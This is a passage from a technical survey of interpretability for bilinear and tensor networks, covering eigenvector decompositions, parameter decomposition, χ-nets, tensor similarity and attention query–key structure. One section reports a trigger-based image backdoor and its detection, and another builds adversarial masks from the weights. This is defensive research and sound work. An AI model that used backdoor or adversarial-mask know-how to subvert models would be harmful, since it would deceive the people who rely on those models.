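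The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. SAEs are much less consistent, although classifying digits is far easier than modelling language. Pearce and colleagues also found that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by just 0.01 per cent or so. In their earlier, smaller classifier, keeping ten per digit lowered it by no more than 1 per cent.

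Related networks give similar results. When Abohwo and Mosen repeated the analysis with their milder gate, the most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 to the bilinear ones, and no eigenvector had a similarity below 0.5. Belrose and Rigg found a recognisable 3 in the top eigenvector of their quadratic approximation to an ordinary ReLU network. The 3 was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, before the network began to overfit.

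Eigenvectors can look sensible as pictures and still poorly explain what a network has learned, so Pearce and colleagues tested them on a puzzle with a known answer, which Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers in 2023. A classifier labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and the challenge is to work out this rule from the network. The researchers who first solved it combined several methods and needed the training data and a hint.

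Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large and the rest were close to zero, and the top eigenvector was the hidden picture. This is good evidence that the method can find a computation without using any data, but the task suits the method unusually well. Squaring the similarity to a picture gives a high value for both the picture and its negative, so a single eigenvector can express nearly the whole rule. The task also has no second feature to multiply by the first, so it did not test whether eigenvectors can separate the features in a conjunction.

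Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build masks, fixed patterns that an attacker adds to every image to make the network classify it as a chosen digit. An eigenvector itself makes a poor mask because it overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits. They therefore took the top ten positive eigenvectors and computed, for each one, a pattern that activates it and leaves the other nine at zero. For the digit 3, this pattern does not look like a 3. These masks lowered accuracy much more than masks with the same pixels in shuffled order, and the network often misclassified the images as the chosen digit.

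In a network trained without noise, they could confine the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of images. They made all the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the network. The directions therefore affect the network's decisions, which the similarity scores alone could not show.

### Higher-order SVD, when neither side is known

Without a meaningful output direction, a researcher can ask the tensor for its most important ones by means of a higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD). Pearce and colleagues use a simple version. They flatten the tensor into an ordinary matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then apply the standard SVD. The layer becomes

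output = σ₁u₁(xᵀQ₁x) + σ₂u₂(xᵀQ₂x) + …

Each uᵢ is an output direction, σᵢ measures its importance, and Qᵢ is an interaction matrix that a researcher can break into eigenvectors as before. The output directions are perpendicular to one another.

On the digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The next direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues judged the results no easier to interpret than those from analyzing each digit separately. They expect the method to be more useful when there are many output classes, though it would then require more computation. They did not report using it on a language model, where not needing output features would matter most.

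### A circuit for negation

For language, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from SAEs. Their main example comes from layer 4 of the six-layer model trained on children's stories, where two output features respond to negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The feature they call not-good promotes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", while not-bad promotes "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

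The strongest interactions between input features that feed the not-good feature behave like an AND gate. Features that promote negative words have large positive weights with negation features, but the weights within each group are small. A negative word or a negation alone therefore has little effect on the not-good feature, but together they activate it and the model's prediction flips from "bad" to "good". The one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions has weights of the opposite sign.

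The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that a single product gives. Suppose, in round numbers, that a negative-sentiment feature has a component of 1 along both eigenvectors, and that a negation feature has 1 along the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue and −1 along the other. Either feature alone gives 0.62 − 0.66 = −0.04. Together, their components sum to 2 and 0, which gives 0.62 × 2² = 2.48. Reversing the sentiment feature changes the sums to 0 and −2 and the result to −2.64, which leaves the not-good feature off.

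Pearce and colleagues then predicted the not-good feature's activation using only these two of the 512 eigenvectors. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activations overall, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The two eigenvectors therefore account for a little under half of the variance overall and nearly 60 per cent when the feature is active.

The negation circuit is the clearest case of a conjunction that anyone has read from the weights of a bilinear language model in this way, but Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked it. They also did not remove the two eigenvectors to check whether the model stopped handling negation. The circuit's weights make a negation and a negative sentiment interact when both are present in one token's activation, which is conjunction. They do not specify which of two adjectives a "not" applies to in a sentence that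 negates one and asserts the other, so the circuit does not show binding.

### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Even an exact decomposition would be hard to interpret if most output features had hundreds of important eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues tested whether a few eigenvectors are enough in three bilinear language models: the six-layer story model and two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, which they trained on web text. At a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, they predicted the activations of SAE output features from only the top few eigenvectors.

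A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65, and adding more raised it steadily. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75. The approximation was most accurate for large activations. Features in these layers thus seem to depend on far fewer directions than the layers could use.

This result is weaker evidence for readable conjunctions than it looks. The correlations cover only inputs on which the output feature was active, so they do not penalise an approximation that also fires when the feature is off. For the product x₁x₂, the sum term alone predicts 0.25 when only one input is present, although the true value is 0. But if both inputs are present at equal strength whenever the output is active, the difference term vanishes and the sum term is exactly right on the inputs the correlations cover. A high score for one eigenvector therefore does not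 show whether a feature needs two inputs or only a single direction.

The result also depends heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one layer of their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated each SAE feature with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
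| Share of model's loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The usual measures of SAE quality barely changed while the correlation more than tripled. In the SAEs with the least training, two eigenvectors approximated one group of features well and another group badly. The second group shrank with more training. Pearce and colleagues take this as a sign of a hidden transition near the end of SAE training. If they are right, the low-rank structure was in the layer all along but was obscured by a poor dictionary, and anyone who finds a high-rank feature would first have to rule out the SAE as the cause.

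### Where eigenvectors mislead

The main attraction of this approach is that the decomposition of the weights is exact and uses no data. In a deep model, however, a researcher must first choose an output direction from an SAE, which was trained on a particular set of texts. If the SAE has no latent for some output, the researcher won't decompose that output's interaction matrix.

Another problem is that the eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, while features in superposition seldom are, so the eigenvectors cannot all match the features. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit feature directions 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and neither matches a feature. The product (a·x)(b·x) has eigenvectors in the same directions, but one of its eigenvalues is negative. Pearce and colleagues expect the problem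 to be worst for outputs with many important eigenvalues.

An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that one of the top eigenvectors for the digit 1 combined 1s with two different slants, one in its positive part and the other in its negative part. It responds to both because its activation is squared. In their story model, the top positive eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to "love to", which could precede many verbs, and to text about putting on clothes, where the next word might be "swimsuit". They expect sparse features to make such mixtures more common in language models. They suggest that if each digit appeared in just one quadrant of its image, an eigenvector would probably contain a separate pattern for each quadrant.

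An eigenvector can also be hard to interpret on its own. The three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of an image probably cancels this activation. Pearce and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that directions be perpendicular and learning a sparse dictionary for the tensor itself.

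*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the bilinear analyses, like other methods that start from a known behaviour and trace the weights responsible for it, give no global account of what a model contains. This is fair to the negation circuit but less so to higher-order SVD, which does not need a behaviour chosen in advance. However, Pearce and colleagues have so far shown higher-order SVD only on digits.

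### Parameter decomposition in ordinary networks

Parameter decomposition is another way to read a network's weights, and it doesn't require a special architecture. It breaks the weight matrices into simple pieces and learns which ones the network needs for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) tests the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), on a small language model. Sharkey, who proposed studying bilinear layers, co-wrote the paper.

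VPD writes a weight matrix as a sum of outer products, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how far the input points along v and adds that much of u to the output. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns and need not be perpendicular, so they can match features in superposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes the four requirements: the pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece must be as simple as possible, each input should need as few pieces as possible, and removing any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need must leave the output unchanged.

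The last requirement matters most for separating real pieces from invented ones. Without it, a decomposition could create a separate piece for every training example, use only that piece on that example, and reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining anything. To prevent this, a second network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 on each token. Training scales down the less important pieces, both at random and in the combinations that an adversary finds most damaging, and penalises any change in the output.

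An earlier method without the adversary gave a first hint that this could work on a real language model. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one piece on "Woods" in the first MLP made "golf" much less likely and hardly affected the other sentence. For Bryant, they had to suppress one piece on the first name and one on the last. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the piece seems to carry the link only from Woods to golf. Because the test used only two sentences, it is weak evidence about where the model stores facts.

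Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. After training, about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and a typical token needed 205. Many pieces had clear roles, such as responding to the start of an emoticon. VPD did not use more pieces when more were available, whereas transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP, kept splitting their features as their dictionaries grew.

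Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model directly, changing the u of one emoticon piece so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a favourable case.

The decomposition is far from exact. Scaling down unneeded pieces at random raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27 per cent of its training. An adversarial search for a harmful combination changed the predictions moderately when given 20 steps and ruined them when given 160. By contrast, the full set of eigenvectors exactly reproduces a bilinear layer's output along the chosen direction.

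For the study of products, the larger gap is that VPD does not explain how the pieces combine. In an ordinary MLP, several pieces of the first matrix feed the same neuron, and its nonlinearity acts on their sum. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one piece influences another, but they acknowledge that this does not reveal the function connecting them. In a preliminary check, they estimated how often two pieces affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs barely overlapped, except for closely related pieces and a few pieces that interacted with nearly all the others. They call the measure crude and leave open how the pieces combine.

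A bilinear layer would answer it by construction. If W breaks into pieces uᵢvᵢᵀ and the layer's other input matrix, V, into pieces sⱼrⱼᵀ, then

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx) = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ ⊙ sⱼ)(vᵢ·x)(rⱼ·x).

Each pair of pieces contributes one product, with a fixed effect on the hidden units. The bilinear tensor shows exactly how directions combine but does not identify the right directions. Parameter decomposition is meant to find those directions, but it does not yet show how they combine.

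VPD may not find the right pieces in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone do not show which one the model uses. The two ways of writing the Alice and Bob output are a small example. Cao et al. therefore learn the pieces together with a sparse dictionary of activations, so that the same latent represents a feature and switches a piece on.

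Cao and colleagues compared the methods by showing a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, and asking for the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, VPD's pieces scored 0.20, the same as guessing, and their own method's pieces scored 0.62. They tested one matrix in each of three models and trained the VPD versions themselves, so a better-tuned VPD might do better. Their method also worked on Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times the size of the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but it had to rely on activations, much as Pearce and colleagues rely on SAEs for their output directions.

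## Whole networks built from products

The methods described so far analyze one layer at a time, but a direction that looks important in one layer may have little effect on the network's final output. In an ordinary network, a researcher has to run the network on data to measure that effect. A network built only from bilinear layers has an exact formula from input to output, so the researcher can calculate the effect from the weights.

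### From pairs to higher powers

Suppose one bilinear layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and a second layer multiplies the two results. The output is x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has degree 4. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers can reach degree 2^L. Appending a constant 1 to each layer's input keeps the lower-degree terms available. For example, two layers can compute x₁x₂x₃ as (x₁x₂)(x₃ · 1) and so detect when three features are present together, which a single layer cannot do.

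The weight tensor now needs one index for the output and one for each of the 2^L copies of the input. In a three-layer network whose activations have 256 entries plus the constant, each output has 257⁸ weights, or about 19 quintillion, which is too many to write out. But if each layer multiplies the outputs of two matrices element by element, the three layers store only about 395,000 numbers.

The large tensor is a tensor network, a set of small arrays joined along shared indices. Researchers usually draw such networks as diagrams, a practice that *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) traces to the physicist Roger Penrose's work in 1971. Each array is a box with one line per index, so a vector has one line, a matrix two and a third-order tensor three. Joining two lines represents contraction, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. *Tensor Methods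 for Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, draws an outer product as two boxes side by side with no line between them, so one of Smolensky's bindings would be a filler box next to a role box. A dot with three lines stands for element-by-element multiplication. A bilinear layer is a dot joined to W, V and P, with one copy of the input attached to W and another to V.

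Stacking layers means replacing each copy of the input with a complete earlier layer, which has two copies of its own input. The diagram for three layers is a tree with one layer at the top, two copies of the middle layer below it, then four copies of the bottom layer and eight copies of the input. The copies of a layer share weights, so each layer is stored only once. The number of weights grows in proportion to the depth, while the polynomial degree doubles with every layer.

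### χ-nets

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) calls a stack of this kind a χ-net. Its only nonlinear step is copying a vector x to form x⊗x, which is nonlinear because doubling x quadruples x⊗x. The rest of the tree is linear in each copy, so the standard tools of linear algebra apply.

Dooms and colleagues rank directions by their weight in the whole network. Running an SVD on each layer separately would rank them by their weight within that layer, but later layers may not use them. The algorithm first works upwards from the input. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix and splits the matrix into two factors. It leaves one factor, whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, in place and moves the other up into both inputs of the next layer. This keeps the network's function unchanged and eventually collects all the differences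 in scale in the final output matrix.

The algorithm then works back down from the output. At each connection between layers, it joins the network to a copy of itself along every line except that one, which gives a square matrix. This takes little compute because, after the upward pass, everything below the connection cancels out. The eigenvectors of the matrix are directions in the activation at that point, and their eigenvalues show how much of the full tensor passes through each direction. The researcher can then delete the least important directions. Dooms and colleagues prove a limit on how much this changes the full tensor, but not on how much it changes the loss.

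χ-nets were tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that is harder to classify than MNIST. A linear model classifies only 23 per cent of these digits correctly.

| Number of layers | Accuracy of ReLU network | Accuracy of χ-net |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 84.2% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The paper's abstract describes the accuracies as equal, but the χ-net's accuracy is 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower at every depth. Dooms and colleagues also found that ReLU networks kept improving with repeated passes over the data, while χ-nets sometimes did not.

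Deleting about 70 per cent of the directions in the three-layer χ-net did not reduce accuracy, and deleting about 90 per cent reduced it only slightly. Analysing layers separately would have missed most of this structure. The table lists the effective number of directions at each connection, a count that gives less weight to minor directions.

| Method | After embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
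|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of each layer | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Whole-network ranking | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

The numbers for the early layers are low because about 90 per cent of the weight in the first two layers' interaction matrices is on products with the constant 1, which leave a value unchanged. Although the network could compute polynomials of degree 8, it mostly added pixels together in its first two layers and multiplied the sums in its third. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the top layer's eigenvectors straight back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits.

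This finding is useful and can't be found from any single layer's weights. But it also means the experiment hardly tested whether people can interpret features that multiply across several layers. Dooms and colleagues expect such interactions to make deeper models harder to interpret. Memory is another obstacle, because the method needs an amount proportional to the cube of the activation's size. For activations of 4,096 entries, a common size in language models with several billion parameters, one layer's flattened tensor would have about 69 billion entries.

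### Attention without softmax

A language model also needs attention. In an ordinary attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value vector, all linear functions of its activation. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Softmax uses exponentials, which no polynomial matches exactly.

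Bilinear attention drops softmax and gives each head two sets of queries and keys. The weight that token i places on token j is the product of two scores:

Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

The head then adds up the values vⱼ, each multiplied by Aᵢⱼ. Each term in the output multiplies five linear functions of the input, four from the weight and one from the value, so the output has degree 5, and two such layers reach degree 25. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are no longer the shares of attention that a token gives to each of the others.

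Bilinear attention also limits the rank of the attention pattern, which is the number of linearly independent rows in the table of weights. The product of two scores equals a single dot product between qᵢ⊗q′ᵢ and kⱼ⊗k′ⱼ. If queries and keys have d entries, these outer products have d², so the rank cannot exceed d². For heads with 128 dimensions, the limit is 16,384. With softmax, the rank can be as high as the number of tokens, so the limit matters only for texts longer than 16,384 tokens. Even on shorter texts, softmax can express a wider range of functions of the queries and keys.

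The same rearrangement can reduce computation. As Riggs explains in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a head can combine the keys and values before it brings in the queries. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, although it also grows with the cube of the head's dimension.

### The cost of a whole tensor transformer

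A tensor transformer uses bilinear versions of both the MLPs and the attention. Riggs's 500-million-parameter models covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. To reach a loss of 3.0 on web text, the tensor transformer needed about 4 per cent more data than the standard model with SwiGLU and softmax. The choice of MLP made almost no difference, so nearly all the extra data was due to the change in attention.

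Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is really anywhere from 15 per cent worse than softmax attention to 10 per cent better. The bilinear attention models had about 10 per cent more parameters, because they had twice as many query and key matrices. Softmax attention also ran much faster, because only it had specialised GPU code, but Riggs treated every training step as equally fast. On the other hand, the design tested was close to the simplest possible polynomial attention, and better ones may exist. The models were not pure tensor networks, because Riggs rescaled the queries and keys in a way that no polynomial can express.

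Deep stacks of products are also difficult to train, because multiplying two large numbers gives a larger one and the growth compounds across layers. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) identifies this instability, rather than a lack of expressive power, as the main reason earlier polynomial networks fell behind. With careful initialisation, smaller batches and stronger regularisation, polynomial image networks of almost 200 layers matched or beat versions with ordinary activation functions. These results weaken the objection that multiplicative networks are not expressive enough, but nobody has shown that they stay competitive at the size of the best language models. Riggs doubts that developers would use them for frontier models if the cost were as high as 50 per cent, and suggests using smaller ones for specific tasks that need high reliability.

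### Comparing two networks by their weights

An exact formula allows a direct test of whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing weights one by one does not work, because reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Comparing outputs covers only the inputs tested. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues propose tensor similarity in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), which extends the cosine between two vectors to whole networks. It multiplies the two full tensors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the tensors' lengths. The tensors must first be made symmetric in their inputs, for the same reason as the interaction matrix of a single layer.

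If one network computes Alice × Paris + Bob × London and another computes Alice × London + Bob × Paris, both output 2 for the ambiguous activation (1, 1, 1, 1). But their interaction matrices have no nonzero entries in common, so their tensor similarity is 0. The other way of writing the first function, which pairs "Alice plus Bob" with "Paris plus London", has a similarity of 1 with the original. Tensor similarity can therefore show that two networks pair features differently, but it can't show which of two equivalent descriptions uses the right features.

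Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer a version that equals the expected agreement between the networks' outputs on random inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution. For a single output without biases, with symmetric interaction matrices A and B, the average product of the two outputs is

2 Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ)(Σᵢ Bᵢᵢ).

The first term is the inner product of the weights. The second raises the score of outputs that tend to have the same sign whatever the input. For example, x₁² and x₂² share no weights, so the first term is 0, but neither is ever negative, and their similarity is ⅓. Computing this average over infinitely many inputs requires only the weights.

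For deeper networks, a recursion avoids writing out the full tensors. It keeps a table G of the inner product between every entry of one network's activation and every entry of the other's, starting from the identity matrix at the input. If the first network's layer has matrices W, V and P, and the second's has W̃, Ṽ and P̃, the next table is

P[(WGW̃ᵀ) ⊙ (VGṼᵀ) + (WGṼᵀ) ⊙ (VGW̃ᵀ)]P̃ᵀ.

The two terms in the brackets cover both ways of matching one layer's pair of inputs with the other's. At the top layer, the sum of the diagonal entries is the inner product of the two networks.

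This shortcut can give a low score to two deep networks that compute the same function, because it makes each layer symmetric separately. Treating all the copies of the input together would require writing out the full tensor. For example, suppose one two-layer network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). These are the same function, but the networks' first layers have no products in common, so the recursion gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor.

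### Forgetting, grokking and a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested models with a single bilinear layer, which do not have this problem. They trained a classifier on the house-number digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s and later put them back. For the output "9", tensor similarity grouped the model trained after the removal with the models that had never seen a 9, and the similarity recovered when the 9s returned. Comparing outputs or raw weights showed these changes much less clearly.

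The second test used grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks are known to solve this problem using waves of particular frequencies. Tensor similarity distinguished the untrained network, the memorising stage and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples was perfect. Consistent with this, the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

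The most practical test involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers added a small black diamond to 10 per cent of the training images and labelled those images "9". The trigger worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. They scored each measure as the average similarity among models from the same stage, before or after the attack, minus the average similarity between models from different stages.

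| What the measure compares | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Testing images with the trigger worked best, but an investigator would have to know the trigger already. Tensor similarity detected the change without knowledge of the trigger and located it in the right output. However, the method needs a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, and it does not reveal the diamond.

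The last test compared 101 training snapshots of a two-layer attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest snapshots from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not work out what the model learned in each period, and they acknowledge that their experiments detect changes better than they trace them to particular components. The recursion's weakness could also matter for this two-layer model, although snapshots from one training run are less likely than separately trained models to implement the same function in different ways.

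Tensor similarity assumes Gaussian inputs, but real inputs are not Gaussian, so the researchers also tested how much the measure depends on that assumption. They trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs. The correlation was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, so many weights had almost no effect on the answer. Language may be closer to this exception, since most possible activations never occur. Counting behaviour on inputs that do not normally occur helps to expose a backdoor, but it could also make two models look different because of inputs neither will ever receive.

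### A tensor for one input at a time

Most existing models are not polynomials. In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) therefore represent an ordinary transformer as a tensor that depends on the input. They run the model on a text, then hold fixed every attention weight, the factor by which each normalisation layer rescales an activation, and the ratio of each hidden unit's output to its input. Every layer is then linear, and multiplying the layers together gives one tensor with four indices, which records how each entry of each input token's activation contributes to each entry of each output token's activation.

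A TensorLens tensor reproduces the model's output exactly, but only for the text it came from. Its coefficients also hide any multiplication between features. For the input (3, 4), one could replace x₁x₂ with 3x₂ and still get 12, but the 3 would no longer be identifiable as x₁. The tensor has weights only for single input variables, whereas a χ-net's tensor has a weight for each combination of them and applies to every input.

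The method Atad and colleagues developed seems to be a good guide to which tokens matter. They hid the parts of an input that it ranked as most important and measured how much the model's final activation changed. On the image model DeiT-Base, the better version of their method scored 0.82, while methods that combine attention weights without a tensor all scored below 0.6. On BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, it scored 0.158 and the others scored below 0.09. Results were less clear for models that predict the next token, as most current language models do.

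Another test averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to new words. On a model with a billion parameters, this method predicted the model's answers better than an earlier linear method for most relations. Both methods did little better than chance on some relations, such as the typical age of people in an occupation.

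Atad and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the tensor's error when the input changes slightly. But the bound includes the full change in the model's output, so it is never smaller than the error from assuming that the output stays the same. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the tensor predicts the effects of a change. Memory limited their experiments to models of up to a billion parameters. For a text of 128 tokens and activations of 768 entries, the size BERT uses, a single tensor has about 9.7 billion entries.

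### Exact but still hard to read

Tensor transformers avoid these approximations but have so far been hard to understand. Riggs, a senior author of the tensor similarity paper, wrote in 2026 that reverse-engineering a language task in these networks was "still really hard", as were some toy tasks. Riggs could not yet interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, and so could not present the design as a safe alternative to ordinary models.

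Part of the difficulty is the number of terms. In a comment on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs discussed an earlier attempt by the AI safety group Redwood Research to split ordinary networks into terms of different degrees. The number of terms grew exponentially, and Riggs expects the same approach to fail on tensor transformers for the same reason. Ranking directions by importance leaves fewer to interpret but does not explain what they mean. The directions still have to be perpendicular, unlike most features in superposition, and the χ-net's top layer still combined many of them at once.

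An exact description specifies what the network computes, but explaining the computation also requires finding features in which it is short enough to follow. The two-layer language model can be written exactly as a polynomial of degree 25, and researchers can tell from its weights when its behaviour changed during training, but nobody has yet worked out from them what it learned.

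## Attention as a product of features at two positions

A tensor transformer drops softmax so that its attention becomes a polynomial. In an ordinary attention head, the scores before the softmax are already products of features at two tokens, so researchers can study these products without retraining existing language models.

### One weight for each query–key pair

Let x be the activation of the token that is attending, called the query token, and y the activation of a token it may attend to, called the key token. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys, the score is, up to a constant scale,

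score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀW_QK y, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

As *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out, the scores depend on the activations only through this one matrix, and its rank cannot exceed the number of entries in a query. Now write both activations as sums of SAE features, x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ and y ≈ Σⱼ z′ⱼdⱼ. The score becomes

score ≈ Σᵢⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀW_QK dⱼ).

Each term multiplies a latent at the query token, a latent at the key token and a fixed weight. Suppose there are only two features, noun and verb, with these weights:

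| | Noun at the key token | Verb at the key token |
|---|---|---|
| Noun at the query token | 0 | −1 |
| Verb at the query token | 2 | 0 |

If the query token has noun strength 1 and verb strength 2, and the key token has noun strength 3 and verb strength 1, the score is

(1 × 3 × 0) + (1 × 1 × −1) + (2 × 3 × 2) + (2 × 1 × 0) = 11.

Almost all of the attention score of 11 comes from the verb at the query token and the noun at the key token. If the two tokens are swapped, the score falls to −4. The symmetric part of the interaction matrix contributes 3.5 in either order, while the antisymmetric part contributes 7.5 in the original order and −7.5 after the swap. A bilinear MLP could not distinguish the two orders, because both of its factors come from the same activation and the antisymmetric part of its interaction matrix cancels.

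Every feature therefore has two roles in attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measures them by multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the next layer's W_Q and by its W_K. The first product shows how the feature changes what its token attends to, and the second shows how it changes the attention its token receives. In the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models studied, features were most involved in attention in the middle layers.

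Asymmetry alone does not provide binding. In a text that says whether Alice and Bob live in Paris or London, the weight on Alice × Paris is the same wherever Alice lives. If each token's activation held only the feature for its own word, swapping the two homes would change the score for each person and city only through the distance between their tokens. For the score to depend on who lives where, the activations must also carry information from the text, such as a tag that Alice shares with Paris if she lives there. The matrix can then give matching tags a high score.

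*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a variant of the SAE, separates each activation into an average and a part specific to the text, which splits the attention score into four terms. The term for the average query and average key shows whether the head favours recent tokens, and the term for the average query and a specific key shows which tokens attract attention from anywhere. The term for the specific parts of both shows which pairs of features match, and in one example one pair had a much larger coefficient than any other.

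Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions. The matrix W_QᵀW_K then becomes W_QᵀR_τW_K, where the rotation R_τ depends on the distance τ between the tokens, so the weight on a pair of features can vary with distance.

### Finding the pairs in the weights

A singular value decomposition writes the score as a sum of products:

score = σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·y) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·y) + …

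In attention, a product of one query feature and one key feature needs only one pair of singular vectors, whereas in a bilinear MLP it needs two eigenvectors that mix the features. The singular vectors on each side are still perpendicular to one another, so it is not obvious that they match real features.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this alignment occurs. They trained small networks both to store features and to attend whenever particular features appeared at the query and key tokens. With one such pair, W_QK had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger network, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs that the head used matched singular vectors. During training, these features had become perpendicular to each other and to the rest.

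These conditions were favourable because the 20 pairs all had different target weights, from 26 down to 7. With equal weights, the decomposition would be as ambiguous as it is for Alice × Paris + Bob × London. The networks could also rearrange their features to suit the head, but the average similarity to the singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even when Franco and colleagues froze the features in arrangements about as uneven as those in GPT-2.

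They could not observe the true features of a real language model, so they tested a consequence of the match: if a head attends because of a few features, a few terms should account for the score. They studied heads already known to matter for a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough, and the number was also small for most of the heads in GPT-2. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors, a few terms were no longer enough. Some of the largest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values, so keeping only the directions with the largest values would miss them.

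Any search of the weights is worth checking against real text, as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) does. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, it takes 16 units on the query side and 16 on the key side, ranks the 256 pairs by weight and tests the top five on prompts.

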